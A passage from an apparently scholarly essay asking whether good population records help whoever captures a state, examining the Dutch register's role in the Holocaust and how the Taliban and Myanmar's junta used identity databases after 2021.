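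Degrave attributes this largely to landowners. When Napoleon fell in 1814, state-appointed experts had mapped about a third of the country. The restored monarchy interrupted the work, and from 1821 it left funding to the departments and gave landowners more influence over the surveying. By 1881, cantons surveyed under the earlier, centralised system collected more tax per person than close neighbours surveyed under the later one. In the published version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), Degrave concludes that the survey failed as a broad fiscal reform but arguably strengthened the state's local reach.

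France changed regime in 1814, 1815 and 1830, before the survey was finished, and again in 1848. Each new government inherited more maps than the last, but the maps did not increase land tax revenue in those decades. A ruler who needs landowners' support may be unable to use precise records of what they own. Records do little for revenue without enforcement, as Okunogbe also concluded in *Becoming Legible to the State* (2025). The same doubt applies to Sweden's 1628 land survey. Lee and Zhang credit it with helping the state monitor its subjects and raise an unusually large army, but historians cited by Degrave say that Sweden never directly used it to revise taxes.

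Land records may strengthen a state indirectly, by making it easier for owners to sell land or borrow against it. Research quoted in the Cato Institute's *Does a government definition of property rights promote economic progress?* found that, between 1950 and 2015, moving from no land records to a full system was associated with an immediate rise of almost 3 per cent in GDP per person. Degrave found no clear effect of this kind in France. Where such growth does occur, it gives the government more to spend on services and defence.

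*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) makes the clearest argument that records are useful to any ruler. It defines state capacity as how far adopting a policy brings about the outcome a government intends, and treats information as a resource that strengthens this link. Information is particularly important because officials can move it from one policy area to another and its use does not depend on a particular leader's preferences. This is a reason for measuring information rather than a finding, but it is close to the claim that records serve whoever holds the office.

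Brambor and colleagues assessed 85 states from 1789 onwards on five institutions: regular censuses, statistical yearbooks, registers of births and deaths, population registers and a central statistical agency. They combined these into a single score using a method from educational testing, which treats each institution like an exam question and estimates a state's overall ability from its answers. Scores rose with extensions of the right to vote, but not with increases in political competition, so countries that gave more people the vote also tended to build the records that a later autocrat would find useful.

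### Armed revolt and capture

Lee and Zhang also tested whether poor age data predict armed conflict. They had 250 observations from 84 countries, and looked for conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths that began within five years of a census. There were 19. In simplified form, they estimated

probability of conflict = a + b × (heaping beyond what income predicts) + c × (income) + other factors.

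With all of Lee and Zhang's controls included, b was about 0.0064 per index point. A country one standard deviation (about eight points) worse than average was roughly five percentage points more likely to see a conflict begin. This is a large difference, since conflicts followed only about 8 per cent of the censuses. Lee and Zhang suggest that officials in regular contact with the population hear about arms smuggling and recruitment, and can tell rebels from bystanders instead of punishing both.

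The relationship disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time. They think this is because scores vary little within a country over so few censuses. It could also mean that some lasting feature of certain countries, such as their colonial history, produces both bad records and rebellions.

If the relationship is real, greater legibility makes a government harder to challenge by force. It should do the same for a captor who takes over the files and keeps them current, since he could use them to find the people organising against him. This inference supports the capture argument, but Lee and Zhang did not test it. They counted outbreaks of fighting, not whether the rebels won, and a coup with fewer than 25 deaths would not appear in their data. Better knowledge also does not protect people from their own government. Rwanda's 1991 census, taken three years before the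 genocide, was the other census with the least heaping for its country's income.

The files might also become less useful to a captor. Alston and Carugati argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that making a society more visible beyond some threshold makes it harder to govern, because surveillance erodes the trust that voluntary compliance depends on. By opacity they mean how invisible people actually are to the state at a given time. Their argument is theoretical and concerns constitutional democracies, but Bodio's troubles with the Italian census show how people may withhold information from a government they distrust. A regime willing to use force would depend less on people's consent, though it would still need somebody to report births, deaths and changes of address.

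The Myers index measures how accurately a census recorded ages. It also leaves out much of what would matter to someone who captured the state, such as whether officials can look up a named person's address or link records between offices. The United States has accurate age data but no national population register. The index of Brambor and colleagues is more relevant because it includes population registers, but it measures whether an institution exists, not who could seize it.

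None of these studies shows that legible states fall more easily or that new rulers govern them more easily. A direct test would examine coups, invasions and elected takeovers to see whether new rulers who inherited better records restored tax collection or arrested their opponents more quickly. It would also have to account for wealth and armed strength, which often accompany good records and help determine which countries are captured at all.

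## The Dutch population register under German occupation

Germany's occupation of the Netherlands, which began in May 1940, comes close to the direct test that those statistical studies could not provide. The Germans took over a working civil service and an excellent population register, a continuously updated file on every resident that included their current address. They used both to deport and murder nearly three-quarters of the country's Jews. Many historians have blamed the register for much of that toll. The Dutch researchers Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes tested this explanation against what happened to people in hundreds of towns and rejected it, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew.

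### A collection of paper people

In the 1930s most governments held a census every five or ten years and separately recorded births, marriages and deaths. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, Methorst and Lentz (1936) explained to readers of a German statistical journal what a population register added. H. W. Methorst was director-general of the Dutch statistical office, and J. L. Lentz was inspector of the population registers. Unlike a census, which captures one moment, their register followed people from address to address and linked them to their families. They called it "a collection of paper people" who represented the real ones at a central point, so that the authorities could find out anything they wanted about a person.

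Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, at first in bound volumes and later on loose cards for each family. According to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes 2009), every resident had an individual card from 1938 and had to report any change of address or marital status. The cards stayed in the town halls of some 1,050 municipalities, but all of these followed the same rules and were supervised by one inspectorate in The Hague.

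*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes Methorst's 1938 report, which said the registration system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and open up new possibilities for social research. By early 1941 Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of the inspectorate, was adapting the system to register Jews, and later did the same for Gypsies.

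### Finding out who was Jewish

The occupiers first planned to have the municipalities draw up a separate list of Jews from the existing cards, which would have required nothing from the Jews themselves. By his own later account, Lentz pointed out that the cards showed only whether someone belonged to one of the two Jewish congregations, whereas the Nazi definition depended on grandparents, and that tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would take years. He also warned that the German security police (Sicherheitspolizei) lacked the expertise to keep such a list in order.

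The inherited files therefore lacked the fact that the new rulers most wanted, so they obtained it by ordering people to supply it. Order 6/1941, issued in January 1941, required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local mayor within a month, though people in Amsterdam had longer. Lentz wrote the detailed rules. The Nazis counted anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents as a "full" Jew, as well as anyone with two who belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse.

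Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis considered 140,001 to be Jews, and that hardly anyone is known to have refused. Lentz's office had expected between 200,000 and 250,000, but Lentz attributed most of the shortfall to a poor estimate. Few people in early 1941 could have foreseen what the Germans would do with the forms. Neighbours and colleagues usually knew who was Jewish anyway. Many people also assumed that officials could easily find the information in existing records, so the old register encouraged them to comply with the new one.

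Officials complied as well. The form had twenty questions, and Lentz's staff checked the answers. They sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms, most often because the mayor had forgotten to initial a date. They told 83 municipalities to fill in or correct somebody's racial classification, and all 83 soon did. In the surviving correspondence, Tammes found no municipality that had sabotaged or disrupted the work. A German supervisor wrote in May 1941 that the Dutch offices had been loyal and had even taken great pains.

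Once the forms were complete, clerks marked each Jewish resident's card in the population register with a J and fixed a clip to the top, so that anyone opening the drawer could find it at once. The inspectorate counted the forms on a rented punched-card machine. It also produced two copies of a special card index, with the help of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, through which the Germans passed orders to the Jewish community. One copy went to the *Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung*, the German agency that selected people for deportation. From July 1941 everyone aged 15 or over needed an identity card, and from January 1942 Jews' cards carried a large black J.

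Captured records can become useless as addresses go out of date. Austria's 1939 census asked about Jewish ancestry, and some historians suspected that the Nazis used it to draw up deportation lists early in 1941. Others, cited by Tammes, doubt this because the addresses were too old by then and had not been transferred to cards. In the Dutch register, addresses stayed current. From October 1941 Jews needed German permission to move house, and mayors had to report anyone who moved without it. In the first half of 1942 the Germans ordered municipalities throughout the country to supply new lists. Most had to send five copies, in German and in alphabetical order, by 15 July. The first train left the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps that same day. Most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or opened the door to the police there.

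### The dot map

The dot map that Scott reprints began in January 1941, when Hans Böhmcker, the German commissioner for Amsterdam, demanded a survey of where the city's Jews lived. Twenty municipal officials produced a first version within ten days, according to Design Museum Den Bosch, and the city then gathered more information. Staff placed dots on a street map by hand, one for every ten Jewish residents. Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* calls the work "unambiguous official collaboration".

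The map probably mattered less to the arrests than its fame suggests. It played a part in a debate over whether to turn parts of Amsterdam into a closed ghetto, which the Germans never managed to do. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish statistics for very small areas, which can guide an operation on the ground, from records that identify individuals. The dot map belongs with the statistics. It could help an official choose a street, but a policeman needed a name and a house number, which came from the cards. Tammes notes that the Amsterdam police, under their collaborating chief, Tulp, had the addresses with them when they took thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings.

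Amsterdam's mayor apologised in April 2025 for the city's role in the Holocaust (Associated Press, *Amsterdam mayor apologizes for the city's role in the Holocaust*, 2025). According to The Algemeiner's *Amsterdam Mayor to Apologize to Jewish Community for City's World War II Persecution* (2025), the city had handed over residents' addresses and its trams had carried thousands of people to deportation points.

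### Three death rates

Seltzer and Anderson put the death rate of Jews at 73 per cent in the Netherlands, 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Historians speak of a "Dutch paradox" because antisemitism had been comparatively weak in the Netherlands before the war. In February 1941 workers in Amsterdam even went on strike against the persecution. The historian Hans Blom, whose argument Croes summarises, thought the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy was decisive, above all its nearly complete population register and hard-to-forge identity cards. Belgians and French people had more of a tradition of evading the authorities, which made their governments' registers less efficient.

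Yet the occupation authorities had Jews registered in all three countries. Belgium had kept population registers since 1847, three years longer than the Netherlands, and every Belgian municipality helped to compile a separate register of Jews. Antwerp hired forty temporary staff and copied changes of address onto the cards every day. France was less thorough. No French census had asked about religion since 1872, and the new form asked only married people for their address. An official responsible for Jewish affairs guessed that a tenth of Jews had not come forward. But in Paris, a police department kept its file of Jews up to date. Tammes doubts that the differences in the quality of registration were large enough to explain such a wide gap in deaths.

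Seltzer and Anderson also note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died less often than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. This is hard to reconcile with Croes's finding that almost everyone registered. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, tested this explanation directly by matching 76,916 people from a May 1941 list of Amsterdam's Jews against records of the dead. Allowing for age, class, religion and other differences, he estimated a survival rate of 24 per cent for one typical group of Dutch-born Jews and 34 per cent for otherwise similar people born abroad. Everyone in the comparison was on the list, so avoiding registration cannot explain the difference. Immigrants may have understood the Nazis' intentions sooner, and German Jews connected with the Jewish Council could obtain temporary exemptions from deportation.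 A few refugees may have stayed off the list, but the study could not include them.

### Comparing Dutch towns

*‘Gif laten wij niet voortbestaan’* (Croes and Tammes, 2004), a doctoral study, examines why Jews in some Dutch towns survived much more often than in others. Croes and Tammes collected the lists that municipalities had made for the Germans in 1941 and 1942 and compared them with a memorial book of the dead. A computer matched people by date of birth and the first two letters of their first name and surname. If it found no match, they counted the person as a survivor. A wrong date or a misspelling at the start of a name could therefore cause a victim to be counted as a survivor, but such errors seem to have been uncommon. The method gave a survival rate of 29.6 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent in the best national estimate.

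They traced 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities that had Jewish residents. Croes lists the results town by town, and they vary widely.

| Municipality | Jews on the list | Survived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3 |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35.4 |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6 |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9 |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1 |
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1 |
| Tilburg | 326 | 63.9 |
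| Zeist | 229 | 67.0 |

All these towns kept the same kind of register and carried out the same order, so registration cannot explain why a Jew in Tilburg was five times as likely to survive as one in Winschoten. Some officials in Zeeland began listing Jews as early as June 1940, before anyone ordered them to, yet Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province. The data include only 174 people from Zeeland, however. Croes concludes that the nearly complete registration of Jews cannot be the reason for the low national survival rate. In his 2009 article, Tammes calls the comparison of municipalities the stronger evidence that registration was not even useful to the killers.

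That conclusion does not follow. If registration had lowered the survival rate by 20 percentage points in every town, the towns would still have differed just as much for other reasons, and comparing them would have shown no effect. Measuring the effect of registration would have required some towns without it, and there were none. Croes and Tammes argue in their introduction that one would not expect large local differences if officials everywhere had registered Jews equally thoroughly. This is true only if registration by itself decided most people's fate. The variation does refute the idea that Jews were doomed once they had registered, but it does not show how many more would have survived if no register had existed.

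Tammes himself gives a reason to think that some would have. He writes in the same article that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to registration, and describes one way registration may have led to deaths. Jews married to non-Jews could claim exemption from deportation. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 "full" Jews said they had a non-Jewish spouse. The inspectorate tabulated the answers and found the total implausibly high, so in September 1942 the Germans made everyone in this group declare their marriage again. By the end of November only about 9,500 had done so. Some people had misunderstood the original question, and the new rules excluded others, such as childless men. Without the tables, nobody might have noticed the discrepancy, and thousands more people might have been eligible for exemption.

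### Comparing occupied countries

Other parts of Europe differed in how they registered Jews. Tammes compared 21 countries and areas under German occupation or allied with Germany and sorted them into three groups.

1. Where the authorities had registered Jews throughout the area before the deportations, between 18 per cent (Bulgaria) and 92 per cent (Kavala, in Greek territory under Bulgarian rule) died.
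2. Where registration was partial or came only after large massacres or round-ups, the rates ran from 50 per cent in Romania to 95 per cent in Latvia.
3. Where there was no registration, fewer than 10 per cent died in Denmark, but at least 90 per cent did in each of the other three areas.

He then fitted a straight line through the 21 points:

percentage killed = 48.8 + 10.6 × group number.

If registration had helped the killers, the death rate should have fallen from group 1 to group 3. Instead, the line rises from about 59 to about 81 per cent. Its slope is not statistically significant (p = 0.196). If registration and death rates were unrelated, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about one time in five. Tammes cautions that the death rates are least reliable where nobody had registered the population, and that others might group the countries differently.

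The larger difficulty with Tammes's comparison is that the killing took different forms. In the Baltic states, Belarus and Ukraine, mobile German units and their helpers shot most victims in or near their home towns. From July 1941, Latvian nationalists and local policemen in Riga probably showed the Germans whom to seize, acting as local trackers in Scott's sense. Registration there began only in September. A survivor from Kavala recalled that registering Jews there had been superfluous because everyone knew who they were. An occupier can do without files where enough people will point out their neighbours, and Tammes notes that antisemitism was stronger in most of the countries without full registration. His comparison therefore shows that registration was not necessary for mass murder, but it is much weaker evidence about a country like the Netherlands, where the Germans could rely less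 on such help from the public.

In Denmark the occupiers had neither a list of Jews nor enough informants. Late in August 1943 three men stole papers from the office of the Jewish community's chairman, and in September German soldiers raided the community's offices. The soldiers found little, because the community's leaders had moved the files into state archives nine days earlier. The Germans' plan to arrest the country's 8,000 Jews then leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 of them by boat to neutral Sweden. The lack of a list gave the Jews time, but the leak and the short sea crossing also helped. Denmark had introduced a population register in 1924, so a register alone did not give an occupier the names of the country's Jews.

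Rome shows that someone with a list may still fail to find the people on it. The SS officer Theodor Dannecker arrived in 1943 with a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, another list from the interior ministry and a map of the city. But rumours of the operation had circulated for days, and many Jews had left or hidden. Tammes makes a useful distinction between making people visible in the files and being able to find them.

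Antwerp offers some evidence that better records did matter. About 65 per cent of its Jews died, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes this partly to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its more careful record of who had collected the yellow star. But Antwerp's police were also more willing than those in Brussels to help with arrests, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the files caused.

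### Other reasons for the Dutch death toll

A civilian administration under the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart governed the Netherlands, and the SS had great influence there. Military administrations ran Belgium and occupied France, and in France the Germans also wanted to maintain a working relationship with the Vichy government. According to de Haan (2010), in *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*, the officials in charge of persecution therefore had much more freedom to act in the Netherlands than in France.

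De Haan also reports Blom's argument that a single German decision could account for the difference in death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium. From March to July 1943 the Germans sent 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to the Sobibor death camp, even though they had interrupted deportations from the rest of Western Europe. The 34,000 were about 24 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, and the gap between the two death rates is 33 percentage points, so these deportations would explain roughly three-quarters of it. They would explain all of it if Croes and Tammes's 2004 figure for Belgium, which implies that about 55 per cent died, is closer to the truth. This explanation does not exclude the register, because the police still had to find enough people to fill the trains.

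Several historians stress that the Dutch resistance organised late. Large networks for hiding people appeared only around May 1943, after the Germans had deported most of those who would die. In Belgium, Jewish organisations had found hiding places for many people by the autumn of 1942. Croes thinks this account makes Dutch Jews look too passive. From September 1942, about half of those in Amsterdam whom the Germans summoned for deportation did not appear, although they risked being sent to the Mauthausen concentration camp. He estimates that at least 28,000 went into hiding at some point. Those who ignored the summons but stayed at home were still at the address on their cards, and the police went there to get them.

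Croes puts most weight on the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the security police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews, while the Germans in Belgium caught at most 8,240 from a hidden population of similar size. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties seized about 8,370 Jews, not all of whom had been hiding. In the province of Utrecht, a loosely supervised squad of Dutch detectives did most of the searching and let many people go, sometimes for money. About half of the province's Jews survived.

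The statistics support him only in part. Croes and Tammes compared the districts of the seven regional security police bureaus. Survival was lower in the district of the most violent bureau, Groningen, than in those of moderately violent ones, but it did not differ significantly between the most and the least violent. It was higher where the police were most active in hunting hidden Jews than where they were moderately active. Croes suggests that the police may have concentrated on places where ordinary deportations had gone badly. Among 47 towns with at least a hundred Jewish residents, survival was also lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German. Towns with National Socialist mayors had lower survival rates too, but this association disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

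Some people also had a better chance of hiding than others. Hiding was possible, since between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men did it from mid-1943 to avoid forced labour in Germany, even though the Netherlands was crowded, had few forests, and shared land borders only with Germany and occupied Belgium. It helped to know people who were not Jewish. In the Amsterdam study, Tammes estimated a survival rate of 63 per cent for Jews with a non-Jewish spouse and 66 per cent for converts to Christianity, compared with 24 per cent for otherwise similar members of the main Jewish congregation. The rate was 37 per cent for senior managers and professionals, and 13 per cent for unskilled workers. The authorities had much the same information about all of these people, but money and friends still helped some of them escape after the police had their addresses.

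### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

People in hiding often needed false papers. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* credits the Identity Card Centre, a resistance organisation, with printing about 80,000 forged identity cards during the war. Its founders in 1942 included Gerrit Jan van der Veen and Willem Arondéus. A good forgery might satisfy a policeman in the street, but an official who compared it with the population register could discover that no such person existed. The forgers therefore decided to destroy the register.

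Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how, on the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of the group dressed as police officers and overpowered the guards. They emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, soaked the paper in a flammable liquid, laid explosives and left. Five explosions followed, and the fire was visible from far away. Part of the building collapsed, but most stayed standing, and only 15 per cent of the data was completely lost.

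The disorder after the fire may have helped the resistance more than the fire itself. The archive was unusable for a long time, and during the clean-up, civil servants in contact with the resistance added false entries, so an official who checked a forged card could find a matching record. Clerks with access to the files could thus use the authorities' trust in the records against the occupiers, but very few Dutch officials had done anything like this in 1941.

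An informer betrayed the group, and the Germans shot twelve men in the dunes near Overveen. The men were aged 20 to 50, according to TracesOfWar.

The attack came too late for most of Amsterdam's Jews. The deportations had been under way for eight months, and the *Zentralstelle* did not depend on the files that were hit, because it had its own card index and the lists that municipalities had supplied in 1942. The trains to Sobibor kept running until July. In April 1944 the Royal Air Force bombed the inspectorate's building in The Hague and destroyed most of the original registration forms, but by then the Germans had deported most of the people who had filled them in.

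In April 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in every population card marked with a J so that the government could destroy them. Many town halls still had copies of the lists they had made for the Germans, and Croes and Tammes later used these to work out which Jews had survived.

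## Afghanistan and Myanmar in 2021: identity systems taken over by new rulers

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. On 15 August the Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, entered Kabul as the last US and NATO troops were leaving Afghanistan. Foreign donors had spent years building databases in Kabul of fingerprints, iris scans and home addresses. Myanmar's generals already knew how their state worked, but its files on the population were mostly on paper and full of errors. If good central records make a captured country easier to rule, the Taliban should have had the advantage.

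### What donors built in Afghanistan

In March 2022, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* described six systems that private companies had built for foreign governments and international institutions, or with their help.

| System | Main contents | What the Taliban obtained |
|---|---|---|
| US military biometric database (ABIS) | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees and staff of US-funded projects | Some handheld devices with data stored on them |
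| Interior ministry biometric database (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers and police | Unclear |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Addresses, relatives, ethnicity, religion and biometrics | Disputed |
| Electronic identity card (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, profession, tribe, religion, and names of father and grandfather | Probably the database, but how much they can use is unclear |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | Probably, according to judges |
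| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details of its staff | Probably, according to a former official |

The interior ministry's database dates from late 2009. Officials used it to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police by comparing recruits' fingerprints with those of prisoners and suspects. In Taliban hands, the same database could identify a former policeman by his fingerprints.

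*The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer 2025), a study for the British government, puts the army and police payroll at about half a million records with at least 40 fields each. The payroll also listed the names, addresses and jobs of two people who had vouched for each recruit. An investigator could look up which local intermediaries to visit, instead of having to search for them as before.

As a safeguard, the identity card system let ministry offices in the seven main regions open records only for their own region, while authorised staff in Kabul could open anyone's. This limited what a dishonest provincial clerk could see, but it did not stop someone who took over the ministry in Kabul from opening every record.

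US troops collected much of their data with a handheld scanner called HIIDE. A serving US military official and former personnel, quoted by the National Security Archive (2021), confirmed that the Taliban had seized some of these devices. Older models kept much of the data on an internal drive. Newer ones relied more on an internet connection but still stored profiles of local people who worked on US projects. Two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that either model could hold at least several thousand profiles, including the US agency each person worked for. According to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, most of the military's data was on secure remote servers, so a captured scanner held something closer to one district's records than to the full national database.

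Accounts differ on whether the Taliban obtained the army and police payroll system. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to it a week before Kabul fell. His contacts in the two ministries and at Netlinks, the Afghan company that managed the system, believed that the US government had taken the servers out of the country. Rimmer writes that the Taliban received all payroll, pension and service details for soldiers and police. His source for the payroll database is a press investigation from August 2021, seven months older than the adviser's account. The adviser was better informed on this point, though his account is second-hand and the US government has not confirmed it.

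Even without those servers, the Taliban had other ways to identify soldiers. The government had paid all of them through Kabul Bank and treated them in military hospitals, and Rimmer says the Taliban obtained the bank and hospital records.

### Documented uses and feared ones

The Taliban had used biometrics before they took power. In 2016 and 2017 journalists reported that fighters were stopping buses, scanning passengers and executing those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* recounts reports that the Taliban also set up checkpoints to look for voter registration stickers, and threatened to kill anyone who had one.

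The best-documented use of a captured scanner after the takeover failed. In November 2021 Taliban forces detained a former military commander for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE device. He said they threatened to kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military. They found no match and released him. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* rightly distinguishes between attempting such searches and having access to the main databases. A scanner that held a few thousand profiles from one area would miss most former soldiers.

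Other reports are harder to assess. A Taliban brigade commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, said in August 2021 that his unit was using US-made scanners to search the interior ministry's databases for journalists and human rights activists. This may be true, but he also had reason to frighten people. A judge told Human Rights Watch that Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's home, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system, though a neighbour or relative could also have told them. Judges on a Telegram group reported that officials at a passport office in Bamiyan had used fingerprints to help identify a colleague, whom they arrested. Human Rights Watch concluded only that the Taliban may have used the captured data in some cases.

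The evidence that the Taliban used ordinary staff records is firmer. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021. As Rimmer notes, it also found that the Taliban had used employment records left by the old government to identify people for arrest and execution. The former commander saw fighters at checkpoints comparing travellers with lists of names and photographs. On the available evidence, such lists did more harm than the iris scans.

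Fear of the databases affected people whether or not the Taliban could search the data. A year after the takeover, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reported that tens of thousands of people were still in hiding. One family never stayed anywhere for more than two weeks.

### What the neighbours knew

In February 2022 someone at the British defence ministry accidentally released a spreadsheet with details of about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The ministry later asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of its intelligence branch, to assess the danger. He thought the leak added little, because the Taliban already had the old government's files, and in a society built on tribes and extended families, people's past jobs were usually well known locally. Afghans who had resettled in Britain told him that the Taliban also relied heavily on social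 media to identify people.

The files or the neighbours alone would have made the leaked spreadsheet largely redundant. Rimmer did not try to separate their effects, so his review cannot show that informants did more than records. It does suggest that in much of Afghanistan someone who captured the state could have managed with informants alone, as the killers did in wartime Kavala and Riga.

His findings also suited a government that wanted to end an expensive relocation scheme, as an MP put to him in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He replied that he had followed the evidence. One witness had told him of a deliberate campaign of revenge, but he could not corroborate it. A survey described in Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* found that more than 40 per cent of respondents had received direct death threats.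 This is strong evidence of danger, but it does not show how the people making the threats found their victims.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and security personnel to the Taliban between August 2021 and June 2023, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan’s Taliban responsible for revenge killings, torture of former officials* (2023). That is fewer than one for every 2,000 records on the army and police payroll. The true number must be higher, since the UN could count only cases it learned of. EUAA's *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse* cites figures from Rawadari, an Afghan human rights group, which recorded 20 killings of former officials in the first half of 2025, compared with 51 a year earlier. Rawadari warned that the fall might reflect poorer information. The UN documented another 14 killings, all of former security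 personnel, between July and September 2025, according to KabulNow's *UN Says Taliban Continue Arbitrary Arrests and Killings of Former Officials* (2025).

Rimmer told MPs that a lack of data was not what kept the Taliban from a campaign of retribution. He thought they were more concerned with people who might resist them now. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had used the register they captured to hunt an entire group, but the Taliban seem to have had no such plan for former soldiers, even though the records made more killings possible.

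### A register built after the coup

In Myanmar, the army took power first and then tried to make the population legible, which reverses the order of events in the capture argument. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes paper archives full of errors, omissions and duplicates. According to another Frontier Myanmar article, the country had never had a reliable central register, which gave activists some respite. With care and luck, they could assume other identities, avoid household checks or bribe badly paid soldiers.

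Under Myanmar's civilian government, people already had to show an identity document to buy a SIM card. In 2019 the transport and communications ministry sought bids for a national database of mobile subscribers' biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar to introduce mandatory biometric data collection for massive national database*. Soon after the coup, the army suspended three articles of the 2017 privacy law that had restricted searches and surveillance without a warrant, according to the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar. In 2022 it made all mobile users register again with an identity number, full name, address and photograph of their face.

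That year the immigration ministry also began typing its paper records into a national database. The ministry claimed the database covered 52 million people, nearly the whole population. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that she and her colleagues often had to guess what was written on the forms. To correct the data, officials began recording the fingerprints, faces and irises of everyone over 10 and giving each person a ten-digit number. By mid-2025 they had registered millions of people, but the database was still full of mistakes about everyone else.

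Police and other officials now search this data with the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). They had been checking travellers against the database at passport offices and airports since at least 2023, and began doing so at highway checkpoints in March 2025, four years after the coup.

Campaigners say PSMS uses AI and facial recognition, and reports variously attribute it to Russian and Chinese developers. But sources told Frontier Myanmar in 2025 that in practice officials were checking people's details by hand. A medical student on strike against the army described a policeman at a table entering bus passengers' identity card details into a tablet. Checking every passenger would have taken too long, so he chose young people from areas where the resistance was strong. Police in Mandalay Region still said they had used the system to arrest 1,657 people at checkpoints between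 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. The total included ordinary criminal suspects and alleged deserters as well as political opponents.

The more recent figures come from groups with different definitions and loyalties. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) cites a claim by the Spring Revolution Database, a resistance group, that PSMS holds data on about 50,000 people whom the army is trying to find. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026), by the conflict monitor ACLED, cites the military's own figure of more than 20,000 people detained for online content between 2024 and May 2026. That is nearly 700 a month, while Human Rights Myanmar puts arrests for online posts at about 60 a month since the coup. The military may be exaggerating to intimidate people, or counting brief detentions that outsiders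 never hear about. In either case, officials and army supporters found many of these people by reading their posts, not by looking them up in the register.

### Finding conscripts

The army began drafting civilians in February 2024, after heavy battlefield losses. Police did not take tablets to highway checkpoints until a year later, and officials first relied on paper records and local intermediaries who knew how to use them. In one village in the Ayeyarwady delta, the heads of ten-household groups passed lists to ward administrators. A resident quoted in RFA's *Forced recruitment underway in Myanmar’s Ayeyarwady region* said they did not need to go door to door because the information was in the family lists.

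Cooperation did not last. According to Burma News International's *Over 20,000 Conscripted Recently*, officials held lotteries for the first two intakes and gave people notice before collecting them. From the third intake, soldiers began seizing people at checkpoints at night. The authorities may have known where many of the men lived, but men who expected a visit could leave.

A research institute founded by military defectors estimates that the army took in more than 60,000 recruits in 2025, six times as many as in 2020 (DMG, *Junta conscripted over 60,000 recruits in 2025, report says*, 2026). The total includes about 4,700 conscripts a month. Unlawful Conscription Watch documented at least 32,974 forced conscriptions in the year to May 2026, according to Burma News International's *Nearly 4,000 people from Arakan State reportedly conscripted by junta*. An estimate of more than 120,000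 conscripts since the draft began is based on an assumed average of 5,000 people per intake.

By late 2026 the searches for conscripts and opponents had largely merged. In a November report in Burmese by DVB, an independent news broadcaster, a Yangon resident describes soldiers, police, immigration staff and ward officials entering homes together. They photograph everyone there and compare identity cards and household lists with the data on their tablets. People close to the local administration said the checks were meant to find strikers, wanted people, anyone linked to the resistance and anyone eligible for the draft. Residents noticed more checks whenever a new intake of conscripts was due.

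PSMS therefore made conscription more precise, but the army could already conscript people without it. The army still relies on ward officials, who accompany the soldiers.

### Passwords, staff and suppliers

In Kabul, the Taliban ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to the criminal case system. Forcing someone to give up a password is easier than forcing a company to provide technical support. A person familiar with one of the Afghan systems told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, to force the company to keep it running. The company refused.

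A central database also needs electricity and a network. A 2015 review of the Afghan identity card system found problems with connectivity, data security and testing even while donors were supporting it. When the Taliban won, many of the foreign contractors left along with the foreign troops. One US officer worried that another state's engineers might help the Taliban extract data from the scanners.

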